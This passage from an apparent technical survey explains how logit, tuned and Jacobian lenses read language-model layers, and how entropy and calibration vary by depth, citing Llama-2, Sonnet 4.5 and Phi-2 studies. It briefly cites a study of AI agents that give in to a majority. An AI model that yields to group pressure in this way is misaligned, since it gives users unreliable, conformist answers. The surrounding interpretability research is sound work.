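The tuned lens passes the vector through an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, and then applies the logit lens:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The constant $b_\ell$ approximates the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ turns the layer's directions towards those that the unembedding uses. Doubling both $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ has no effect, because the normalisation comes afterwards. The map can still make the distribution flatter or sharper by moving more or less of the vector into directions that barely affect the logits.

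Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which makes the tuned lens nearly or exactly a logit lens at the outset. The model then reads ordinary text, and at every position the training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence from the final distribution to the lens's distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

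The divergence is zero only if the two distributions give every token the same probability, so the lens has to reproduce the model's confidence as well as its top token. The divergence doesn't depend on which token actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's distribution as the target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned.

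"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trained lenses on part of each model's own validation data and tested them on another part, where that data was available. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so the paper used that of the Pile, a large collection of English text. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of lenses took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, the map for one layer has about 590,000 parameters. A new unembedding would need about 38 million, and the paper reports that it was slower to train and often performed worse.

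Under this objective, an ideal tuned lens would be no more confident, on average, than the last layer. The vector at one position doesn't fully determine the final distribution, because later layers also bring in information from earlier tokens. Suppose two prompts produce the same vector at layer 10, but the final distribution over two tokens is (0.9, 0.1) for one and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. The lens must give both prompts the same distribution, and the KL divergence is lowest when that distribution is (0.5, 0.5). Its entropy is then 0.69 nats, although each final distribution has 0.33. In general, an average of distributions has at least their average entropy, and its top probability is at most their average top probability. A real tuned lens is limited to an affine map, so its confidence may not follow this pattern.

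### How well it matches the output

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. It had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log loss, was lower at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. The lower perplexity shows that individual predictions improved. Low bias alone would not show this, because a readout that ignored the prompt and always returned the model's average distribution would have no bias.

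A lens trained on one layer of Pythia-12B usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers. It performed worse on layers whose covariance matrices were less like those of the layer it was trained on, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss in performance. This supports the explanation that drift causes part of the logit lens's error.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) later applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured next-token correctness at each layer. The figures here are for selected layers, numbered from 0 to 11.

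| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens does better than the logit lens at every layer before the last. The gap peaks at 8.2 percentage points at layer 6 and falls to 2.9 by layer 10. Temperature doesn't affect the top token, so these gains must come from correcting offsets and directions, and the table can't show whether the tuned lens also has the right scale. The logit lens does fairly well on GPT-2, so the gap may be larger on other models.

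Balogh also recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens's top token was correct. At 53% of positions, it was never correct. It was correct at some layer for the other 47%, but at the last layer for only 39%, so at about 8% of positions an earlier layer had the right token and the final prediction was wrong. Some of these would be lucky guesses of common words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares readouts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from Anthropic. The tuned lens predicted the model's next-token distribution best at every depth. In the first third of the network, however, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. When the researchers removed the constant, the two lenses produced almost the same distributions. The constant is the same for every prompt,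 so it can make the average prediction more realistic without extracting any more information from the layer.

This probably explains part of the early gain in Balogh's table. It also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens's first guesses are mostly very frequent tokens. A top probability of 0.2 for "the" at layer 2 may be close to right for English text in general, but it would be a poor measure of the model's confidence about this particular prompt.

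### Predicting the output is not the same as reading the layer

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, so it can learn any pattern in the layer that helps predict the output, including patterns that the model doesn't turn into an answer until later layers. Suppose a layer encodes that a question is about a planet's colour, and the answer to such questions in the training text is usually "red". The lens could learn to output "red" from this alone, before the model has identified the planet.

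Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens can rank predictions of the output above the intermediate concepts a model uses to reach it. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some of its distributions. The Jacobian lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", and then "red". When the researchers tested for known intermediate concepts on six sets of prompts, the tuned lens did worse than both other readouts, and on two sets it found almost none. The tuned lens is built to predict the next token, which in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so there was little reason to expect it to show the intermediate concepts.

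There is also evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions that most affected the lens's output, then erased each from the model's vectors and measured the effect on the final distribution. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction affected only the lens.

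The two findings are compatible. Erasing a direction at layer 18 shows that later layers use it. They may use it to work out the answer, while the lens converts it straight into a prediction of that answer. A tuned lens that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 at layer 15 is evidence that the output is predictable from that layer, but much weaker evidence that the model has reached its answer there.

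The difference matters for finding the layer at which the model became confident, but it may not matter for stopping the computation early, which requires only a good prediction of the output.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues has a different basis. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the final vector would change if one slightly changed each entry of the vector at layer $\ell$. The researchers compute it by backpropagation, for the same position in the text and for all later ones, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

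$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

With $J_\ell$, the top tokens are those that the vector would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, on average across contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

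The Jacobian lens found intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Removing its direction for an intermediate step, on questions that require one, also changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the readings from Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

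After the softmax, the results are positive and sum to one, but they aren't usable as next-token probabilities because the average covers later positions as well as the current one. A high value for "Mars" may mean that the word could come up several sentences later, so no single event has a frequency that the value should match.

The formula also leaves out a constant. Near a typical vector $\bar h$, whose final vector is $\bar h_L$, a linear approximation to the final vector would be

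$$h_L \approx \bar h_L + J_\ell\,(h_\ell - \bar h) = J_\ell h_\ell + (\bar h_L - J_\ell \bar h)$$

The Jacobian lens keeps only $J_\ell h_\ell$ and drops the constant term. In the tuned lens, that role is played by $b_\ell$, which accounted for most of that lens's early advantage in predicting the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives conditions under which the average Jacobian approximates the best linear readout. The connection is that, by Stein's lemma, the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting linear prediction if the vectors follow a normal distribution. Rogue dimensions are one reason to doubt that real vectors do, and even a perfect slope would not supply the constant.

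The default version of the lens for Sonnet 4.5 also leaves out the model's last layer. Gurnee and colleagues stop the derivatives one layer short because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They suggest this may be because that layer specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. If so, the lens omits a part of the model that matters a great deal for confidence.

Their measurements support this reasoning. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three readouts at matching the final distribution, and through most of the network it did worse than the uncorrected logit lens. They do not regard this as a defect, since they designed the Jacobian lens for a different purpose.

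Researchers who have adopted the method mostly use it for ranking. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, counts how often a word is among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for a control word. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), by contrast, describes the softmax output as a probability for each token. But a top value of 0.6 can't be read as a probability until the values have been fitted to observed frequencies on separate data, as one would do with entropy.

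A self-described beginner tried to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 and reported in a blog post that it did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own final top token. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was slightly better, with a median rank of 220 against 221. The author first averaged the Jacobian over only 30 sequences, but using 150 made little difference.

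The Jacobian lens's worse result on this test matches what Gurnee and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5. It also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is more surprising because it is supposed to capture what the model may say later. The small sample is a reason for caution, although in Sonnet 4.5 averaging over ten prompts was enough for the lens to beat the others at finding intermediate concepts. The post did not test for such concepts, and both its models are small and from a family that suits the logit lens, so it leaves open whether the Jacobian lens works on small models at all.

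A readout can rank the right token fairly high just by favouring common tokens. One of the author's variants set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, and with this change the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

### Which readout to use

The tuned lens seems the best choice for a confidence score meant to predict the model's final token. It is trained to match the model's final distribution, and it corrects offset and direction and, at least partly, scale. It requires a short training run and one extra matrix multiplication per reading. The main alternative is a trained exit head, though one that simply copies the final head tends to be overconfident.

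The logit lens requires no training, and in Sonnet 4.5 all three readouts converge over the last few layers. It is a reasonable choice for those layers, or for a first look at a model on which it is known to work. Fitting one temperature per layer, by minimising the same KL divergence as the tuned lens, improves it with little extra compute. This corrects the average scale but not the offset, the drift or the variation of $r(h)$ between positions. Because the logit lens has no training target, it is also less prone than the tuned lens to give the model's final prediction before the layer itself represents it, so it is better for studying what a layer contains, provided the layer is late enough to be readable.

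The Jacobian lens is meant to show which concepts a layer holds, and its ranks are more useful than its softmax values. *U-Space* (2026) still builds an uncertainty measure on it, using directions for chosen words, read two-thirds of the way through the network, rather than the top softmax value.

Matching the final distribution more closely does not necessarily help detect wrong answers, because a perfect match would reproduce the model's confident mistakes.

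A trained lens also has to suit the model and the text. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens for LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it. *Silent Dissent* more cautiously recomputed the Jacobian lens for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which took only 100 sequences. To check a lens on text from the intended use, one can compute the KL divergence between its distribution at each layer and the model's final distribution, then do the same for a fixed distribution that ignores the prompt. If the lens does no better than the fixed distribution at a given layer, neither its top-token probability nor its entropy is worth using there.

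## When a peaked intermediate distribution is not confidence in the answer

Even with a readout that suits its layer, low entropy or a high top-token probability means only that the distribution over tokens is concentrated on a few of them. The layer is committed to an answer only if its top token is the one the model will output. A middle layer can put most of its probability on a token to which the last layer gives little, and neither score alone can distinguish this from a layer whose top token is the final output.

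### An English word before the Chinese one

The best-known example comes from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text is about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the models prompts that list four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is 花, the Chinese for "flower". The researchers used Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of both words directly from each layer's distribution.

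On this prompt, the logit lens shows "flower" as the top token in intermediate layers of Llama-2-7B, and 花 takes over only near the end. The pattern held on average over 353 prompts that asked for German, French or Russian words in Chinese. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, it had three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Leading word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 9.7 nats (14 bits) | neither |
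| 41–70 | 0.7–1.4 nats (1–2 bits) | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the maximum entropy is 10.4 nats, so the distribution is close to uniform in the first half of the network. An entropy of 0.7 to 1.4 nats is far lower. Since entropy can't be below $-\ln p_1$, where $p_1$ is the top token's probability, an entropy of 0.7 nats implies a top probability of at least 0.5, and 1.4 nats implies at least 0.25. Someone who stopped at layer 60 because the entropy was low would usually get the English word. During the later switch to Chinese, the entropy rises only slightly as probability moves from the English word to the Chinese one.

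At layer 60 the distribution peaks on "flower", which is the right concept in the wrong language. The low entropy there may be a good sign that the model can translate the word, but it is weak evidence that "flower" will still be the top token at the final layer.

The detour through English also depends on the task. It appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, but when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose along with that of the English one.

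### Is the model translating into English?

Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that Llama-2's middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English tokens because of the training data. They prefer this to the explanation that Llama-2 first answers in English and then translates. The probability of "flower" would then partly measure how close the concept is to an English word, and the model may never have been about to output that word.

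The evidence is a measure called token energy, which compares how well a vector lines up with the unembedding's token directions to how well those directions line up with one another. It stays around 20% until layer 70, then rises to about 30%. Before that rise, much of the vector lies in directions that barely affect the logits. Later layers can use information stored in those directions, but the logit lens doesn't show it.

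Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this explanation by changing the model's vectors. They ran Llama-2-7B on two prompts, one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. At a chosen layer, they copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the second and let the model finish. The output depended on the layer:

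- Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layers 12 to 16, it gave "limone", the Italian for "lemon".
- From about layer 17, it gave "libro", the Italian for "book".

The last position therefore encodes the output language by about layer 12 and the concept a few layers later. In the 32-layer model that Wendler and colleagues tested, the probability of English starts to rise only around the middle layers. If the same order holds for the "fleur" prompt, the model already encodes Chinese as the output language when the lens shows a peak on "flower".

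In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. This increased the probability of the right Chinese word, whereas averaging should have blurred the concept if each vector were tied to its own language. The result held for several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and supports a shared concept representation, at least for simple words. The order in which language and concept arrive is less general, since the researchers cite parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

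In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found the same English stage in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, for words that carry much of the meaning. They also found that steering a model by adding vectors to its internal states worked better when the vectors were computed from English text than from text in the prompt's language. This suggests that the closeness to English affects how the model works and is not just a product of the lens. The result is compatible with a concept representation that leans towards English.

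The leading language also varies with the model and the readout. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) repeated the translation test without English as a source or target language. Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability across layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, which both had more multilingual training.

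Bayazit and colleagues then read the same vectors in three ways on exam questions in other languages. The logit lens put more probability on English, while the tuned lens put more on the language of the question. The third method fits a cluster of vectors for each language and checks which cluster a new vector falls into, without predicting tokens. It also gave English less weight than the logit lens did. There is no independent record of a model's internal language, so they can't determine which method is right. A confident reading of "English" at layer 20 therefore depends partly on the method used to read it.

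### Entropy profiles

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happens across a model's layers using entropy alone. For each token the model generates, the method applies the logit lens at every layer and records the entropies in order, which gives the token's entropy profile. Profiles from several tokens can be averaged or placed side by side.

Ali and colleagues interpret the change from one layer to the next,

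$$\Delta H_\ell = H_\ell - H_{\ell-1}$$

A rise in entropy is "expansion", in which the set of candidates for the next token grows, and a fall is "pruning", in which it shrinks. The candidates are the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than 0.6.

Changes in entropy went along with changes in the number of candidates, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88 in four Llama and Gemma models. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates. The correlations show that entropy is a reasonable proxy for the size of the set, which isn't obvious because a long tail can add a lot to entropy. The overlap between layers is weaker support for a stable set of candidates that grows and shrinks. If neighbouring layers shared 90% of their candidates and dropped tokens never returned, only about 12% of the original candidates would be left after 20 layers.

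Profiles differ between model families. GPT models start with high entropy and sharpen gradually, while the typical Llama profile starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls at the end. Models of different sizes within a family have similar profiles once depth is expressed as a fraction of the network. (The low start isn't universal among Llamas. Llama-2 was close to uniform in its early layers, and an appendix to *Entropy-Lens* compares the larger Llama models with GPT.)

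Low entropy in the first few layers is a good reason not to equate a concentrated distribution with confidence. These layers have done little processing of the context, so their distributions are unlikely to reflect a firm prediction of the next word. In some models, the logit lens at these layers mostly returns the token just read, which would also give low entropy. An entropy profile doesn't show which token is most probable, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

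Ali and colleagues also tested whether expansion and pruning matter for performance. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they found the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy, skipped them by setting their updates to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from skipping random layers. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping expansion layers also reduced accuracy more than skipping pruning layers in three of the four Gemma models. In the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma2-2B-it, skipping pruning layers reduced accuracy more.

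This shows that layers with large entropy rises are often important, but not that adding candidates is what makes them important. When entropy starts low and climbs to a plateau, the largest rise probably comes early, and later layers may depend on an early layer for other reasons. Random skipping doesn't control for this, because it removes layers from all depths. A better comparison would skip other layers at about the same depth.

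### The same change from scale alone

A change in the scale of the logits can also produce what looks like expansion or pruning. If every logit $z_v$ is multiplied by a positive number $s$, the entropy of the resulting distribution $p$ changes with $s$ as follows:

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

The variance of the logits, with each token weighted by its probability, can't be negative, so scaling up the logits never raises the entropy, and lowers it unless all the logits are equal.

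Suppose one token has a logit of 2, nine have a logit of 0 and the rest are negligible. The top probability is 0.45, the entropy is 1.89 nats and it takes four tokens to exceed a total probability of 0.6. Doubling the logits raises the top probability to 0.86 and lowers the entropy to 0.72 nats, and one token is enough to exceed 0.6. By the definitions above, the model has pruned three candidates, even though the order of the tokens hasn't changed.

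The final normalisation can make the distribution more or less peaked from one layer to the next, because it acts as a temperature that varies with the vector being normalised. *Entropy-Lens*'s sample code applies this normalisation before the unembedding.

Both of Ali and colleagues' checks would pass in such a case. When the scale rises, entropy falls and the number of candidates falls or stays the same. The larger set contains the smaller one, so the overlap is high. Differences between families could also partly reflect scale, since GPT-2 and Llama use different normalisations. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the architecture or training produce a family's profile.

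Changing the scale of the logits can't change which token leads, so the switch in Llama-2-70B must involve something more, although the scale probably changes too. A rise in token energy from 20% to 30% implies that the typical logit grows by roughly half. That alone would lower the entropy, but the entropy rises slightly as probability is split between the two words.

One can test whether entropy changed between two layers only because the logits were rescaled. To do this, one divides the earlier layer's logits by a single temperature, chosen to minimize the KL divergence between its distribution and the next layer's. If the remaining divergence is near zero, rescaling is enough to explain the change in entropy, but if it is large, the next layer has also changed the tokens' logits relative to one another.

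### Low entropy in latent reasoning

Models that reason step by step normally write each step as text, and each token becomes the next input. In latent reasoning, some of these inputs are vectors that don't correspond to any one token. Coconut, one such method, trains a model to take its own last-layer vector as the next input. One hope is that such a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, a property called superposition. High entropy at these latent positions would be a sign of superposition.

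In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words. In a typical puzzle, Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, and the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. At the latent positions, the entropy under the logit lens was low at all 12 layers. In a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, entropy was high in the early layers and had fallen by layer 8 or 9.

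When the researchers compared the probabilities of the words in the puzzle, the final answer, "blicket" in this example, was the most probable from the first latent step, and the intermediate "wug" never was. The unusually early low entropy therefore probably doesn't reflect growing certainty about each step. In the version with written reasoning, the correct next step was the most probable until the end, when the answer overtook it.

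Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then removed the latent steps altogether. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%, and the largest drop among four fine-tuned models was one percentage point. They concluded that these models had learned a shortcut, getting the answer from the question in one pass and then copying it through the latent positions.

The peak was on the right answer, but it wasn't evidence of reasoning at those positions, because it may have carried over from the previous position. The input to a latent position is a last-layer vector, which the unembedding usually turns into a peaked distribution, and the layers may do little to change that vector.

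The shortcut doesn't cover every puzzle. In 17 of 500 test examples, the model was right with the latent steps and wrong without them. In those examples, the final answer received only about 25–35% of the probability on the puzzle's own words, which doesn't show how the answer ranked in the full vocabulary.

Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. In a two-layer model, latent positions had higher entropy than written reasoning steps, with probability split between the correct next step and wrong alternatives. Removing the latent steps reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

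High entropy can be just as misleading about the answer. The same researchers gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, inputs that blend the embeddings of several likely tokens. When its predictions had high entropy, the competing tokens were usually prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different answers to the problem.

### Recording the token as well as the score

Entropy stays the same if the probabilities are reassigned to different tokens, because it sums the same terms either way. Ali and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a vocabulary has no natural order. But it means that a distribution with 0.9 on "flower" and one with 0.9 on 花 can have the same entropy. Top-token probability and the margin have the same limitation, since neither depends on which tokens hold the probabilities.

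The following invented example has only three tokens, "flower", 花 and "bloom". At the last layer, their probabilities are 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04.

| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Entropy (nats) | Its rank at the last layer | Probability of 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | flower | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 70 | flower | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 花 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.90 |

Layers 55 and 80 have the same top probability and the same entropy. Under *Entropy-Lens*'s definition, the number of candidates goes from one to two and back to one, so the profile shows an expansion followed by a pruning, but doesn't show that one word has replaced the other.

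A flat entropy curve is no evidence that the top token stayed the same, because the token can change without a dip in confidence like the one at layer 70. Each layer updates the probabilities in a discrete step, which can skip the point where the two words tie. A smooth change would have to pass through that tie, where the top probability is at most 0.5 and the entropy at least 0.69 nats. Averaging over prompts hides the dip further when the switch happens at different layers.

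Recording three more values makes the difference visible. The first is the top token itself, including any leading space. The second is that token's rank at the last layer. A rank of 1 means it is also the final token, a rank of 2 or 3 suggests a close competitor, and a rank in the thousands suggests that later layers discarded it or that the readout was poor. The third is the probability that the intermediate layer gives to the eventual output. In the example, this probability rises from 0.04 to 0.44 to 0.90, a change that the entropy does not show.

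The last two require a full run of the model, so they can't help decide whether to stop early on a new prompt. On a sample of prompts, they can show whether the token that peaks at a given layer is usually the final token. A useful summary is the share of prompts on which the layer's top token has a probability of at least 0.6 and differs from the final one. Bayazit and colleagues use a similar measure for languages, counting the cases in which the most probable language has a probability of at least 0.6 and isn't the prompt's language. They report it separately from entropy and from the probability of the leading language.

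When an output can begin with several different tokens, the third record should add up their probabilities. Dumas and colleagues took all the translations of a word from a multilingual dictionary, added up the probabilities of their first tokens, and let no token count towards two languages or concepts. Without that precaution, a fragment such as "an", which is common in English, French and German, could make a word appear probable at a layer when it isn't.

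## Testing calibration layer by layer

Recording each layer's top token and its probability shows when a layer disagrees with the final output, but not whether a probability of 0.8 at layer 20 means an 80% chance of being right. To test that, researchers have to count right and wrong predictions at each layer and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They have published only a few such measurements, which cover probabilities far more than entropy.

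### Setting up the test

The readout matters because it sets the scale of the logits, and it is easy to get wrong at the last layer. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, applied the model's final normalisation to every layer's vector except the last, which already included it. If they had normalised the last vector again, or left the earlier ones unnormalised, some of the difference in calibration between layers would have come from the code.

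The next choice is which token to check for correctness. Own-token calibration takes the probability of the layer's top token and checks whether that token is right. Final-token calibration takes the probability the layer gives to the model's final token and checks whether the final token is right. In an invented example, layer 20 gives its top option a probability of 0.75 on each of 100 questions, and that option is the model's final answer on 80 of them.

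| Questions | Layer 20's top probability | Layer 20's choice right | Layer 20's probability for the final answer | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |

Layer 20 and the last layer both have an accuracy of 62%. The own-token ECE is 0.13, the difference between the constant confidence of 0.75 and the accuracy of 0.62. The final-token ECE is zero, because 75% of the answers with a confidence of 0.75 are right, as are 10% of the answers with a confidence of 0.10.

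Final-token calibration always uses the last layer's answers, so it requires a full run of the model and its accuracy is the same at every layer.

On multiple-choice questions, researchers must also choose whether to measure confidence over the full vocabulary or only the answer options. The full-vocabulary score is the probability of the top token, whatever it is. The options-only score is the highest probability among the option letters after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. With four options, this score can't be below 0.25, and random guessing is right 25% of the time. Readers can use these two numbers to check which score a study used.

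Ten bins of equal width are common. Even a perfectly calibrated score then has an ECE above zero, because each bin's accuracy varies by chance and the absolute values stop the errors from cancelling. If bin $m$ has $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions and a true accuracy of $a_m$, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated score is roughly

$$0.8\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\sqrt{\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the bin's accuracy, and 0.8 is the average size of a normally distributed error, measured in standard deviations. If 1,000 predictions fall evenly into ten bins and $\sqrt{a_m(1-a_m)}$ is typically 0.4, the formula gives about 0.03. With 100 predictions it gives about 0.10, so an ECE of 0.10 on 100 questions is no evidence of miscalibration.

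Confidence intervals for the ECE usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the predictions with replacement and recomputes the ECE a few thousand times. Resampling adds noise, which pushes the ECE up. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 resamples in *Beyond the Final Layer*, which tested calibration in more than 100 languages. For Aya, a multilingual model, the average ECE outside English was 0.2677, barely inside the 95% interval of 0.2674 to 0.2906. To compare two layers, it is better to resample the same questions for both and look at the difference in ECE, because the layers share much of the noise.

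### Overconfidence in the late layers of Phi-2

Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure own-token calibration in four open models. They focused on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft with 32 layers, and on MMLU, whose subjects they sorted into four groups of about 3,000 to 4,700 questions each. The prompts contained no worked examples and ended with "Answer:", so that the next token would be the letter of an answer option.

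In the early layers, accuracy is about 25%, the same as random guessing. This suggests that the researchers compared only the four answer letters, since an early layer's top token in the full vocabulary would rarely be a letter. Accuracy starts to rise at layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. The ECE then peaks near layer 28 and falls until the last layer, 31. Diagrams of accuracy against confidence show that the calibration error in the late layers comes from overconfidence.

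On the humanities questions, Joshi and colleagues report a final accuracy of 0.4748, an ECE of 0.0345 and a maximum calibration error (the largest gap in any bin) of 0.0740. With 4,705 questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.015, so the remaining miscalibration is small but probably real. They plot the peak at layer 28 but do not state its value, so readers can only estimate the size of the improvement from the curve.

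The other models show a similar rise and fall on MMLU. All four have 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Model | Accuracy starts rising | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Joshi and colleagues call the final fall in ECE a "confidence correction phase", in which the model adjusts its confidence after settling on an answer. The timing fits Llama-3-8B best, where accuracy is flat for eight layers before the ECE starts to rise. In Llama-2-7B, the ECE rises while accuracy is still improving, so overconfidence begins before the answer has settled. In all four models, though, the fall comes after accuracy has levelled off.

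The logit lens could produce the same curve by itself if the scale of its logits were too large at layer 28. The model never outputs layer 28's distribution, so it may have had no overconfidence to correct. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens, or after fitting a temperature at each layer, would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the top option that the logit lens gives at layer 28 is about as accurate as the final layer's, but its probability is too high.

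The pattern is harder to see outside MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also tested grammatical judgements (CoLA), cause and effect (COPA), film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), each with two options. Phi-2's accuracy on these tasks rises gradually from layer 22 to layer 28, so a change in calibration could reflect better answers. Calibration was noisy on CoLA and COPA and improved steadily on Rotten Tomatoes. On TruthfulQA, Phi-2 was underconfident, especially in earlier layers. Llama-3-8B did so poorly on most of these tasks that we can learn little from its calibration curves, although the late fall appeared again on COPA.

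### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in Phi-2's residual stream that controls calibration. They took the updates from the last three layers, scaled each to length one and averaged them:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{h_i - h_{i-1}}{\lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a positive multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream at selected layers from 22 onwards lowered both the ECE and the maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. The researchers computed $\hat c$ on the humanities questions, and it also worked on the other MMLU groups and on TruthfulQA.

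Similar directions tested in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did not improve calibration consistently. Neither Phi-2's vector nor the method for finding it carries over to these models, even though their ECE shows the same fall in the late layers.

The success in Phi-2 may also have a simpler explanation. The direction is an average of what the last layers add, so inserting it earlier supplies part of their contribution in advance. It could also work through the normalisation, because any added component that favours no token flattens the distribution, which improves calibration wherever the layer is overconfident. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on this particular direction.

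In another experiment, the researchers removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's directions, which other work had linked to confidence through "entropy neurons". Accuracy stayed about the same and the ECE changed only slightly. The calibration direction was not confined to those weak directions, so its effect seems to be separate.

### Ordinary words in the middle layers

Singh and colleagues looked for the same late correction in a different task, asking three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake. They labelled the two answers A and B and randomised the labels for each article, because models tend to favour A. They used the logit lens to compute confidence both from the top token in the full vocabulary and from A and B alone.

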